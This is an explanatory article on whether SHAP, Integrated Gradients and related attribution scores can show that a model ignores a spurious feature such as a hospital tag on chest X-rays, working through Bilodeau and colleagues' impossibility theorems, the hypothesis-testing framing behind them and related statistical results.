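# Can feature attributions show that a model does not use a spurious feature?

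## What do feature attributions measure, and when does a model rely on a spurious feature?

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by giving each feature of the input, such as a pixel or a patient's age, a score for its part in that output. A high score suggests that the feature mattered. Users often take a score near zero as proof that the model ignores the feature. This inference matters most for features that the model ought to ignore.

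Chest X-rays provide a well-known example. Radiology technicians place a small metal token on the patient, in the corner of the image, to mark left and right, and these tokens differ between hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers attributed the gap to sicker patients and looser labelling at Mount Sinai. Because of this gap, knowing which of the two hospitals an image came from is enough to predict its label fairly well. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) A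 neural network trained on images from both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The hospital tag is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) use nearly this definition in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They add that only someone who knows the domain can decide whether a feature meets it, because no statistic computed from the images could show that a metal token is irrelevant to pneumonia.

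A model that learns to use such a feature has learned a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training images are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always in the other two corners. The network could solve the task with at least three rules, based on shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or position. All three rules would also work on a test set drawn from the same source as the training set, so that test set can't show which rule the network learned. The network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved to other corners.

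An engineer who receives a finished pneumonia network therefore has reason to ask whether it uses the tag, and the test accuracy cannot tell them. A near-zero attribution for the tag may not tell them either. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for rich classes of models, some of the most popular attribution methods can do no better than guessing at such questions. The implications for the engineer depend on what the scores measure and on what "uses the tag" means.

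### The methods

Write $f$ for the model and $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ for the input. The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes and the others stay put:

$$\text{Gradient}_j(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_j}.$$

Gradients of image networks tend to look noisy. *SmoothGrad* (2017) adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients at the noisy copies. LIME, from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), fits a simple model to the complicated one near the input. For an image, it typically divides the picture into patches, greys out random sets of patches, records the network's outputs, and fits a linear model to them, giving the most weight to the least altered pictures. The coefficients are the scores. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all measure the model's behaviour close to $x$.

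Integrated Gradients and SHAP also look further away, at a baseline. A baseline is a reference input, or a distribution of inputs, against which the method compares the input in question. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, who introduced Integrated Gradients (IG), justify it by the way people assign blame: to call something a cause is to compare what happened with what would have happened in its absence. For images they suggest a black picture as the "absence". IG then moves in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input and adds up the gradient on the way:

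$$\text{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\, d\alpha.$$

Integrated gradients (IG) was designed to fix a flaw in the plain gradient. For example, a model's output might rise from 0 to 1 as its only feature goes from 0 to 1, then stay at 1. At the input 2, the gradient is zero even though the output differs from its value at the baseline 0. IG gives the feature a score of 1.

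Because of the first factor in the formula, IG gives a score of exactly zero to any pixel that has the same value in the input and the baseline, whatever the model does with that pixel. With a black baseline, for example, every pixel of a black tag scores zero.

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and rests on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players. For a set $S$ of features, let $v_S(x)$ be the average output when the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$ and a random draw $X$ from the baseline supplies the rest:

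$$v_S(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{S^c})\big].$$

The score of feature $j$ is the change in this average when $j$ joins the set, averaged over the sets that it could join. In the notation of Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*,

$$\text{SHAP}_j(x) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{j\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(v_{S\cup\{j\}}(x) - v_S(x)\big).$$

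With two features, the sum has two terms of equal weight, one for adding feature $j$ first and one for adding it second. The number of sets grows exponentially with the number of features, so software such as KernelSHAP estimates the scores from a sample of the sets.

This is the interventional version of SHAP, which fills in the missing features without regard to the ones it keeps. Lundberg and Lee's definition was conditional, filling them in with values that tend to accompany the kept ones. Conditional SHAP can therefore give a nonzero score to a spurious feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model's output is simply the opacity of the lungs, opacity averages 0.6 in tagged images and 0.2 in untagged ones, and the two kinds are equally common. For a tagged image with opacity 0.6, conditional SHAP gives the tag a score of 0.1, because learning that the tag is there raises the expected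 opacity from 0.4 to 0.6. Interventional SHAP correctly gives it zero. Practitioners mostly use the interventional version, chiefly because it is easier to compute, and "SHAP" alone usually refers to that version.

### Completeness and linearity

IG and SHAP share two properties on which the impossibility proof depends. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the average output on the baseline:

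$$\sum_{j} \phi_j(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)],$$

where $\phi_j$ stands for the score of feature $j$. (IG needs a mild smoothness condition for this. The condition that Sundararajan and colleagues gave was too weak, as Bilodeau and colleagues point out.) Linearity, in the sense of Bilodeau and colleagues, concerns models without interactions, those of the form $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$. In such a model each feature's score must depend only on its own function $f_j$, its own value and its own baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same word for a different property, that the scores of a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores.

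In a model without interactions, the two properties together imply that the score of feature $j$ must be $f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)]$, its contribution at this input minus its average contribution on the baseline.

A small example makes this concrete. Let $a$ be the opacity of the lungs and $t$ the brightness of the tag, both between 0 and 1, and let the model be

$$f(a,t) = 0.5a + 0.4t^2.$$

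The input is an image with $a = 0.6$ and a fully bright tag, $t = 1$, so the output is 0.7. The baseline is a blank image with $a = t = 0$. For SHAP, adding the tag first raises the output from 0 to 0.4, and adding the tag after the opacity raises the output from 0.3 to 0.7. Both increases are 0.4, so the tag's score is 0.4. For IG, the gradient for the tag at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from the baseline to the input is $0.8\alpha$, and its integral from 0 to 1 is also 0.4. The opacity gets 0.3 from both methods, so the scores sum to 0.7, as completeness requires.

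In the last two rows, the model and the image are the same and only the baseline changes, to a collection of images with an average opacity of 0.4.

| Baseline | Score of the tag | Score of the opacity | Output minus baseline average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Half the images tagged, half not | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All images tagged | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the last row the tag scores zero, yet erasing it from the image would cut the output from 0.7 to 0.3. The zero is correct, because the score compares the tag's contribution in this image with that of the tags in the baseline. The mixed baseline can also give a zero. A tag of brightness 0.71 contributes about 0.2, which is the average contribution in that baseline, so it scores about zero even though the output rises steeply with brightness at that point.

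If a model does not depend on a feature at all, both IG and interventional SHAP give that feature a score of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues list this property among their axioms, and it is part of why people expect a zero to mean "unused". But the engineer needs the converse, that a zero score implies no dependence. The axioms guarantee this only when the input and a single-image baseline differ in the tag and nothing else. Completeness then makes the tag's score equal to the whole change in output, so a zero shows that swapping one tag value for the other does not change the output. A real X-ray and a black image differ nearly everywhere, so the guarantee does not apply to that comparison.

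The uniqueness theorems behind the two methods don't close the gap either. Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties they considered desirable, and Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. But the two methods can disagree. For the model $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, IG gives the features 1 and 0, while SHAP gives each one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly points out that each proof of IG's uniqueness fixes the kind of attribution and the path in advance. IG's score of 0 for $x_2$ also doesn't rule out strong dependence. In this example, small changes to $x_2$ don't affect the output, but setting it to 0 lowers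 the output from 1 to 0.

### Three ways of not using the tag

That example shows that whether "the model does not use $x_2$" is true depends on which changes one considers. For the hospital tag, we should distinguish at least three claims.

The narrowest claim is that the model has no *local reliance* on the tag: for a given X-ray, changing the tag within a stated range leaves the output unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues test this claim, using a watermark on an X-ray as their illustration. The claim must specify both an input and a range. For example, at the input 2, the one-feature model that levels off at 1 has no local reliance for changes of up to 1 in either direction, but it does for changes of up to 2.

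A broader claim is that the model has no *global reliance on the data support*, the set of inputs that the data distribution can produce. This means that the model gives the same output for any two X-rays in that set that differ only in the tag. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use this condition to define when a feature can be discarded, and they let the set of inputs vary.

A broader claim is that the model has no *global reliance on the extended support*. The extended support is a wider set of inputs that contains every combination of feature values found in the data, even values that never occur together, such as a Mount Sinai token on an NIH scan. A model with no global reliance on the extended support also has none on the data support, because the extended support includes it.

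The reverse does not hold, as hospital tags show. Suppose that every Mount Sinai scan has one kind of token, every NIH scan has another, and the hospital can always be identified from the rest of the image. Then no two X-rays in the data differ only in the token, so the claim about the data support is true of every model, even one that reads only the token.

Adebayo and colleagues measured reliance in a way that avoids this problem. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after pasting a hospital tag onto all images of pre-pubertal children. To check a network, they pasted the tag onto untagged images that the network had not classified as "pre-puberty", and counted how often its answer switched to that class. They called a network spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every artefact and class they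 tried. The training data contained no older hands with the tag, so the check concerns the extended support.

Which claim an engineer should care about depends on how the model will be used. For a single patient's result, local reliance may be enough. For a network that will stay in the hospitals it came from, the data support is the natural set, as long as nobody changes the tokens. A network that moves to a new hospital will receive new combinations of features, so only a claim about the extended support gives much reassurance. That claim can be too strict, however. If the features are single pixels, the extended support includes images that combine pixels from thousands of scans, and a model may respond to the tag in that visual noise without ever doing so in a recognisable X-ray. Treating the whole tag as one feature and the rest of the image as another gives a more sensible set.

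### What the data contain and what the model does

All three claims are about the model. A fourth claim, that the tag carries no information about the label, is about the data. It neither implies the other three nor follows from them, because a network with random weights will respond to an uninformative tag, and a network can ignore a highly informative one.

Zech and colleagues tested how networks behave when the hospital an image came from helps predict pneumonia. They assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% while varying the rate at each hospital. When the rate was 5% at both, the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, and the network did about equally well on new images from the two hospitals (AUC 0.739) and on images from Indiana (0.732). When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at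 the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana, evidently because the network had learned to use the hospital to predict pneumonia.

That result is about the hospital, though, and the token is only one sign of it. The same team trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Heatmaps showed that this network had learned to detect the token. But when the team divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. So even a sound proof that a pneumonia network ignores the token would not show that it ignores the hospital. Geirhos and colleagues describe the case as if the pneumonia classifier had learned to spot the token, but the heatmaps came from the hospital network.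 They show that a network could use the token, but not whether the pneumonia network did.

### Near-zero scores in the design of clinical trials

People have acted on near-zero attributions when more was at stake than a benchmark result. In 2021, Ruishan Liu, James Zou and colleagues published a study in Nature on the rules that decide who may join a cancer drug trial. These rules exclude patients with abnormal blood counts, for example, and many trials fail for lack of participants. The team's software, Trial Pathfinder, simulated trials under different rules using the health records of 61,094 people with advanced lung cancer, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Expands the Reach of Clinical Trials* (2021). For each set of rules, it computed a hazard ratio, which compares the death rate of patients on the drug with that of patients on the alternative. Each rule then got a Shapley value, which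 *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* describes as the average change in the hazard ratio from adding that rule, over all combinations of the others.

Several common eligibility criteria scored close to zero. Liu and colleagues wrote that such values "correspond to eligibility criteria that had no effect on the hazard ratio". Bilodeau and colleagues quote this sentence as typical of the practice.

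A Shapley value of zero does not by itself show that a rule has no effect, because the value is an average and opposite effects can cancel. Suppose a trial can apply two rules, A and B. The hazard ratio is 0.80 with neither rule, 0.75 with A alone, 0.80 with B alone, and 0.85 with both. Adding A lowers the ratio by 0.05 without B and raises it by 0.05 with B, so A's Shapley value is zero. A trial designer who dropped A for that reason would still change the ratio by 0.05, up or down depending on whether B is applied.

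However, Liu and colleagues had better evidence than the Shapley values. They simulated many combinations of rules, and the hazard ratio varied little among them, as *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* notes. Large cancelling effects would have made it vary more. They also simulated the relaxed rules, which roughly doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the hazard ratio by 0.05, according to *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design*. The case for relaxing the rules rests on those simulations and does not depend on the Shapley values.

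## How does reading an attribution become a hypothesis test?

An engineer who judges from the tag's score whether the pneumonia network uses the tag can wrongly flag a network that does not use it or wrongly clear one that does. Bilodeau and colleagues treat the decision as a hypothesis test, in which each mistake has a rate.

The test starts from a model class $\mathcal{F}$, the set of networks that the engineer cannot rule out in advance. Fix one X-ray $x$, and let $N$ be the set of images that differ from $x$ only in the tag's brightness, by at most $\delta$. The null hypothesis is that the network belongs to $H_0$, the networks whose output is constant on $N$. The alternative is that it belongs to $H_1$, the networks whose output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere on $N$:

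$$H_0 = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : f(x') = f(x) \text{ for all } x' \in N\},$$

$$H_1 = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : |f(x') - f(x)| \ge \varepsilon \text{ for some } x' \in N\}.$$

(Bilodeau and colleagues' own formula puts the bound on the output itself, while their explanation of it concerns the change in the output. The version here follows the explanation, since only the change bears on whether the network uses the tag.)

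The two sets don't have to cover the whole class. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, a network whose output changes by 0.02 as the tag fades belongs to neither set, and no verdict on it counts as a mistake. The engineer therefore has to decide how much reliance would matter before testing for it.

The test is a function $h$ that turns the attribution scores into a number between 0 and 1, the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis and so flagging the network. People usually read attributions with a threshold test, which sets $h = 1$ if the tag's score is further from zero than some cutoff $c$, and $h = 0$ otherwise. The framework allows any function whose only input is the scores. The engineer may not erase the tag and run the network again, because the question is how much the engineer can learn from the scores alone.

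### Specificity and sensitivity

Write $\phi(f)$ for the scores that the attribution method gives for network $f$ at $x$. Bilodeau and colleagues judge a test by two worst cases:

$$\text{Spec}(h) = \inf_{f \in H_0} \big[1 - h(\phi(f))\big], \qquad \text{Sens}(h) = \inf_{f \in H_1} h(\phi(f)).$$

Specificity is the worst-case probability that the test clears a network that does not rely on the tag, and sensitivity is the worst-case probability that it flags a network that does. The symbol "inf" stands for infimum, the largest number that none of the values falls below. The infimum equals the minimum when there is one, but an infinite class of networks may not have a minimum. For example, if a test flags a series of networks with probabilities 0.51, 0.501, 0.5001 and so on, no probability is the smallest, but the infimum is 0.5.

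A worst-case rate is a guarantee that holds no matter how common each kind of network is. An average would be less strict, but calculating it would require knowing how common each kind is.

Bilodeau and colleagues swap the terms "type I error" and "type II error" in the text of their paper, but this does not affect their formulas. In statistics, a type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and a type II error is failing to reject a false one. Specificity is therefore one minus the type I error rate, and sensitivity, which statisticians call power, is one minus the type II error rate.

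An invented class of eight networks shows how the rates behave. Four have no local reliance on the tag, and their tag scores are 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06. A network can ignore small changes to the tag and still get a nonzero score, because the baseline is further away than those changes. The other four rely on the tag, and their scores are 0.03, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40.

| Cutoff | Non-reliant networks cleared | Reliant networks flagged | Worst-case specificity | Worst-case sensitivity |
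|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.025 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 | 0 |

Raising the cutoff flags fewer networks of both kinds, so specificity can only rise and sensitivity can only fall. The worst-case columns contain only zeros and ones because the score fully determines whether the test flags a network, and one mistake takes the rate to zero. At a cutoff of 0.05, the test is right about six of the eight networks, but it doesn't guarantee a correct result for any of them.

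No cutoff gets all eight right, but another function of the scores could. Because the scores all differ, a test could flag the network at 0.03, clear the one at 0.06, and treat the rest as before. An impossibility result therefore has to cover every function of the scores, not just cutoffs.

### The ROC curve and random guessing

This trade-off is usually shown with an ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against one minus specificity as the cutoff moves. A curve with points between the corners requires average rates over a collection of networks, such as those in the "of 4" columns above. The AUC that Zech and colleagues reported for their pneumonia networks is the area under an ROC curve. For the eight networks above, the AUC is 15/16, because a reliant network outscores a non-reliant one in 15 of the 16 pairs.

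A test could ignore the scores and flag each network with the same probability $\tau$. Its sensitivity, the probability of flagging a reliant network, would be $\tau$, and its specificity, the probability of clearing a network that is not reliant, would be $1-\tau$. As $\tau$ runs from 0 to 1, these tests trace out the diagonal of the ROC plot, where specificity equals one minus sensitivity. Bilodeau and colleagues refer to these tests as random guessing. They include the test that clears every network, which has perfect specificity and zero sensitivity. Their theorem is that, for rich model classes, no test based on SHAP or IG scores has worst-case rates above this diagonal.

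Doctors use the same criterion for diagnostic tests. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* (Silveira, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) uses the rule that a test is useful only if its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. Its main example is the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. At a cutoff of 1.1 ng/mL, the test has a sensitivity of 83.4% and a specificity of 38.9%. At 4.1 the figures are 20.5% and 93.8%, and at 10.1 they are 0.9% and 99.7%, which add up to barely more than 1. High specificity alone doesn't make a test useful, since a test that never gave a positive result would have a specificity of 100%.

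### How much a clear result is worth

The engineer wants to know how likely it is that a network uses the tag, given that the test has cleared it. That depends on both rates and on how likely reliance was beforehand. If $\pi$ is the prior probability of reliance, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{reliance} \mid \text{clear}) = \frac{\pi(1-\text{Sens})}{\pi(1-\text{Sens}) + (1-\pi)\,\text{Spec}}.$$

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 networks rely on the tag, a prior of 20%. A test with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.9 clears 20 of those 200 and 720 of the other 800, so about 2.7% of the 740 cleared networks rely on the tag. A test with sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.1 also clears 20 of the 200, but only 80 of the other 800. Of these 100 cleared networks, 20% rely on the tag, the same as the prior, so the engineer has learned nothing. This test is on the diagonal, where a clear result is equally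 likely whether or not the network uses the tag.

High sensitivity is not sufficient, but it is necessary. Even with perfect specificity, a test with a sensitivity of 0.1 would clear 180 of the 200 reliant networks along with all 800 others, so a cleared network would still have an 18.4% chance of being reliant. Sensitivity also matters more than specificity when the aim is to clear a model. Silveira and colleagues compare two tests for a disease with a prior probability of 50%. After a negative result, the chance of disease is 2.4% if the test has a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.80, but 16.9% if it has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98.

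Medical students learn this as "SNOUT", the rule that a negative result on a sensitive test rules out the disease. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* argues that the rule ignores prevalence, and that even an insensitive test can appear to rule out a rare disease. If only 1% of networks used the tag, 99% of those cleared by a coin toss would not use it. So when an auditor reports that nearly all cleared models turned out fine, the result may reflect how few models used the tag to begin with.

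These calculations treat the two rates as exact, but the framework gives worst-case rates. If a test guarantees at least 0.9 on both and the prior probability of reliance is 20%, the probability after a clear result is at most 2.7% for any mixture of networks that each fit one of the two hypotheses. A poor guarantee also gives only an upper limit, so the actual probability may be lower. For example, the cutoff of 0.05 in the table has worst-case rates of zero. If the four networks in each group are equally common, though, the test clears a quarter of the reliant networks and three quarters of the others, and a clear result lowers the probability of reliance from 20% to 7.7%. To rely on that figure, the engineer has to know which networks are common, and can't learn that from the scores.

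### Failing to reject is not evidence of absence

Statisticians have long warned against a similar inference in significance testing, that a non-significant result shows there is no effect. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, writes that around half of scientific papers make this error. A test may fail to reject the null hypothesis because there is no effect, or because the test had little chance of detecting one. *Statistical significance and its critics* notes that a rule of inferring the null hypothesis from every insignificant result would have a high type II error rate.

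Halsey's remedy is the equivalence test, which takes a meaningful effect as the null hypothesis and tries to reject it. His invented example compares the heart rates of red deer when walking and when rutting, and treats a difference of less than 10 beats per minute as unimportant. The ordinary test gives $p = 0.245$, which is inconclusive. Two further tests check whether the difference could be as large as 10 beats in either direction. They give $p = 0.003$ and $p = 0.01$, which justifies concluding that any difference is too small to matter.

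For the hospital tag, the corresponding null hypothesis would be that the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$. The test would then need high sensitivity, so that it rarely leads us to conclude that a network does not use the tag when it does. But swapping the two hypotheses does not make the scores more informative. It only swaps which rate is called sensitivity and which is called specificity, so a test on the diagonal stays on the diagonal.

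Earlier attempts to make attribution statistically rigorous mostly guarded against the opposite error, reporting a feature as important when it is not. *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (2019) gives a procedure that limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of such errors among the features it reports as important. This is useful to someone who acts on the reported features, but it does not show that the omitted features are unimportant.

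*SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) connects Shapley values directly to significance tests. Its test fills in missing features as conditional SHAP does, and checks whether adding feature $j$ to the kept ones changes the distribution of the model's output. The average change is one of the terms in the feature's conditional SHAP score, and Teneggi and colleagues prove that this term bounds the expected p-value. The test is for increases in an output between 0 and 1. At the 5% level, one can expect to reject the null hypothesis of no change if the term is above 0.95, but not if it is below about −0.22. Teneggi and colleagues call the values in between noninformative, and these include zero and nearly every value that a term is likely to take in practice.

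### A classical test with the same defect

In Bilodeau and colleagues' framework, the network, input and baseline determine the scores, so any randomness comes from $h$ or from errors in computing the scores. A classical test uses a random sample from an unknown distribution, so a larger sample usually helps, but collecting more X-rays would not improve this test.

But some tests in classical statistics also cannot beat guessing. Let $X$ be the brightness of the tag, $Y$ the pneumonia label and $Z$ the rest of the image. $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given $Z$ if, once $Z$ is known, $X$ gives no further information about $Y$. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves a limit on tests of this hypothesis at any fixed sample size. If a test wrongly rejects the hypothesis with probability at most $\alpha$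 for every continuous distribution in which it is true, then the test also rejects with probability at most $\alpha$ for every continuous distribution in which it is false. A valid test at the 5% level would therefore detect a real dependence at most 5% of the time. In one respect this is worse than a bound on worst-case sensitivity, because it holds for every such dependence, however strong.

The proof hides one variable inside another. Suppose that some test detects a particular dependence with probability greater than $\alpha$. Cut off the expansion of $Z$ after very many digits, and write the leading digits of $X$ after the last digit kept. The new $Z$ is almost the same number as the old one, but anyone who knows it exactly can read off $X$ (to as many digits as were copied). Replace $X$ by this rounded version, and it tells one nothing about $Y$ that the new $Z$ does not, so the two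 are conditionally independent. Yet the altered sample is so close to the original that the test still rejects with probability greater than $\alpha$, which breaks its guarantee. (The full proof adds a little noise to keep the distribution continuous, and takes more care over tests with irregular rejection regions.)

*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a distribution. Two quantities each consist of independent noise plus the thirtieth decimal digit of a third. The first two seem strongly related, and the third seems irrelevant, unless one looks at its thirtieth digit.

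Testing becomes possible under assumptions that exclude such cases. If $Z$ takes only two values, one can test for ordinary independence among the samples that share each value. Valid tests with real power also exist when the distribution of $X$ given $Z$ is known. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) assumes a monotone relationship, and *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) assumes that the conditional distributions vary smoothly with $Z$.

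He and colleagues doubt that hidden digits explain why these tests so often fail on real data. They studied popular kernel-based tests and traced the false alarms to ordinary errors in estimating how $X$ and $Y$ depend on $Z$. A proof that some distribution defeats every test does not show that such distributions are common, and the same caution applies to worst-case results about networks.

Shah and Peters' theorem is also about information in the data, not about what a given network uses. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) draws a similar distinction between two ways of computing SHAP values, and argues that the choice should depend on the application. The hardness of testing conditional independence does not carry over to the network, because someone who has the network can change a patient's tag and run it again to see whether the diagnosis changes, which someone studying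 only the data cannot do. Bilodeau and colleagues prove a limit that arises because their tester has only the scores.

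## Why can SHAP and Integrated Gradients do no better than guessing?

A test that uses only attribution scores must give the same result for any two networks with the same scores. If one network relies on the tag and the other does not, the test cannot be right about both. Bilodeau and colleagues (Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, January 2024) prove that rich model classes always contain such pairs if the attribution method is complete and linear, as SHAP and IG are.

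Their main result, Theorem 3.3, concerns any two hypotheses about how the output behaves while feature $j$ moves within $\delta$ of its value in the input. For every test $h$ that uses only the scores,

$$\text{Spec}(h) \le 1 - \text{Sens}(h).$$

So every test lies on or below the diagonal of the ROC plot. The two hypotheses can be the ones the engineer wants to tell apart, that the output is constant and that it changes. They can also be about recourse. For example, someone refused a loan may want to know whether a higher income would raise or lower their predicted risk of default.

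The theorem makes two assumptions:

- With positive probability, the baseline's value of feature $j$ lies outside the range from $x_j - \delta$ to $x_j + \delta$. For an X-ray with a fully bright tag, a black baseline and $\delta = 0.2$, this is true, because a brightness of 0 is well below 0.8.
- The model class contains piecewise linear extensions. A piecewise linear function of one feature has a graph made of straight segments joined end to end. The assumption is that one can take any such function inside the range, continue it outside with straight lines of any slope, and still have a member of the class.

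### A model with one feature

Bilodeau and colleagues illustrate the argument with a single feature $t$. The input is $t = 0.1$, $\delta$ is 0.2, and the baseline is uniform between −1 and 1. The question is therefore how the output behaves for $t$ between −0.1 and 0.3. With only one feature, completeness determines the score:

$$\phi(f) = f(0.1) - \frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} f(t)\,dt.$$

SHAP, IG and every other complete method agree here.

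The first model relies on the feature. Between −0.1 and 0.3, its output is $t - 0.1$, which rises from −0.2 to 0.2 and is 0 at the input. The output stays at −0.2 to the left of this interval. To the right, it continues from 0.2 with a slope $m$ that we can choose. The left part of the integral is $-0.2 \times 0.9 = -0.18$. The middle part is zero because its negative and positive halves cancel. The right part is $0.2 \times 0.7 + m \times 0.7^2/2 = 0.14 + 0.245m$. The total is $-0.04 + 0.245m$, which is zero when $m$ is about 0.163. With that slope, the average output on the baseline equals the output at the input, so the feature's score is 0. A model that always outputs 0 also gets a score of 0.

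The opposite mistake is just as easy to construct. If the output is 0 up to 0.3 and has slope $m$ from there, the integral is $0.245m$ and the score is $-0.1225m$. A slope of about −8.16 therefore gives a score of 1, even though no change to the feature within the range affects the model's output.

The table gives the slope beyond 0.3 that produces each combination of behaviour and score.

| Output between −0.1 and 0.3 | Slope for a score of 0 | Slope for a score of 1 |
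|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0 | 0 | −8.16 |
| Rises with slope 1 | 0.163 | −8.00 |

The correct verdict depends on whether the model is constant or rising (the row), but a tester sees only the score (the column). Suppose a test flags a model with probability $p_0$ if the score is 0 and $p_1$ if the score is 1. Its worst-case specificity is at most one minus the larger of these probabilities, and its worst-case sensitivity is at most the smaller one. The two rates therefore add up to at most $1 - |p_1 - p_0|$, which equals 1 only if the test is equally likely to flag a model with either score. A test with a cutoff of 0.5 flags the constant model whose score is 1 and clears the rising model whose score is 0, so both of its worst-case rates are zero, whereas flipping a fair coin would make both 1/2.

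### The proof for many features

Theorem 3.4 generalises this construction. For any piecewise linear behaviour inside the range and any score, some model in the class has both.

The proof needs only models without interactions, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$. For these, as the first section noted, any complete and linear method gives feature $j$ the score

$$\phi_j(f) = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[f_j(X_j)].$$

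Linearity prevents a method from moving credit from one feature to another, which completeness alone would allow because it fixes only the sum of the scores.

Let $g$ be the behaviour that we want inside the range, and suppose that the baseline sometimes takes values above $x_j + \delta$. (If it only takes values below $x_j - \delta$, the same argument works in mirror image.) Set $f_j$ equal to $g$ inside the range, keep it constant to the left, and continue it to the right with slope $m$. Write $A$ for the average of $f_j(X_j)$ when $m = 0$, and let

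$$B = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; X_j - x_j - \delta)\big],$$

the average distance by which the baseline exceeds the range. Then

$$\phi_j(f) = g(x_j) - A - mB.$$

The score equals $s$ when $m = (g(x_j) - A - s)/B$. In the one-feature example, $B$ is 0.1225 and $A$ is −0.02 for the rising model, so the slope is again 0.163. The first assumption guarantees that $B$ is not zero, so $m$ affects the score. The second guarantees that the finished model belongs to the class.

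Theorem 3.3 now takes three lines. Let every other feature's function be zero, so that its score is zero too. Use the construction twice, once with a behaviour that satisfies the null hypothesis and once with a behaviour that satisfies the alternative, and choose the slopes so that feature $j$ gets the same score both times. Both models then have the same list of scores, $\phi^*$, and any test flags them both with probability $h(\phi^*)$. Since specificity and sensitivity are worst cases,

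$$\text{Spec}(h) \le 1 - h(\phi^*), \qquad \text{Sens}(h) \le h(\phi^*),$$

and adding the two inequalities gives the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues put the consequence this way: for every model that a test gets right, there is an equally simple one that it gets wrong. They also extend the theorem to groups of features, which matters for the hospital tag because it covers many pixels.

### Changing the score of an existing network

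One can do the same thing to a network of any complexity, so the engineer can't dismiss these examples on the grounds that a pneumonia network has interactions and these models don't. When two networks are added together, their SHAP or IG scores add too, so adding a small piece to a network changes the network's scores by the scores of that piece.

Recall the model from the first section, $f(a,t) = 0.5a + 0.4t^2$, where $a$ is the opacity of the lungs and $t$ is the brightness of the tag. For an image with $a = 0.6$ and $t = 1$ and a blank baseline, the tag's score was 0.4. Now add the term

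$$r(t) = 0.5\max(0,\; 0.8 - t).$$

This term is 0 for every image whose tag has a brightness of at least 0.8, and it is 0.4 on the blank image. It therefore adds $0 - 0.4 = -0.4$ to the tag's score, which becomes 0. Fading the tag from 1 to 0.8 still lowers the output from 0.7 to 0.556.

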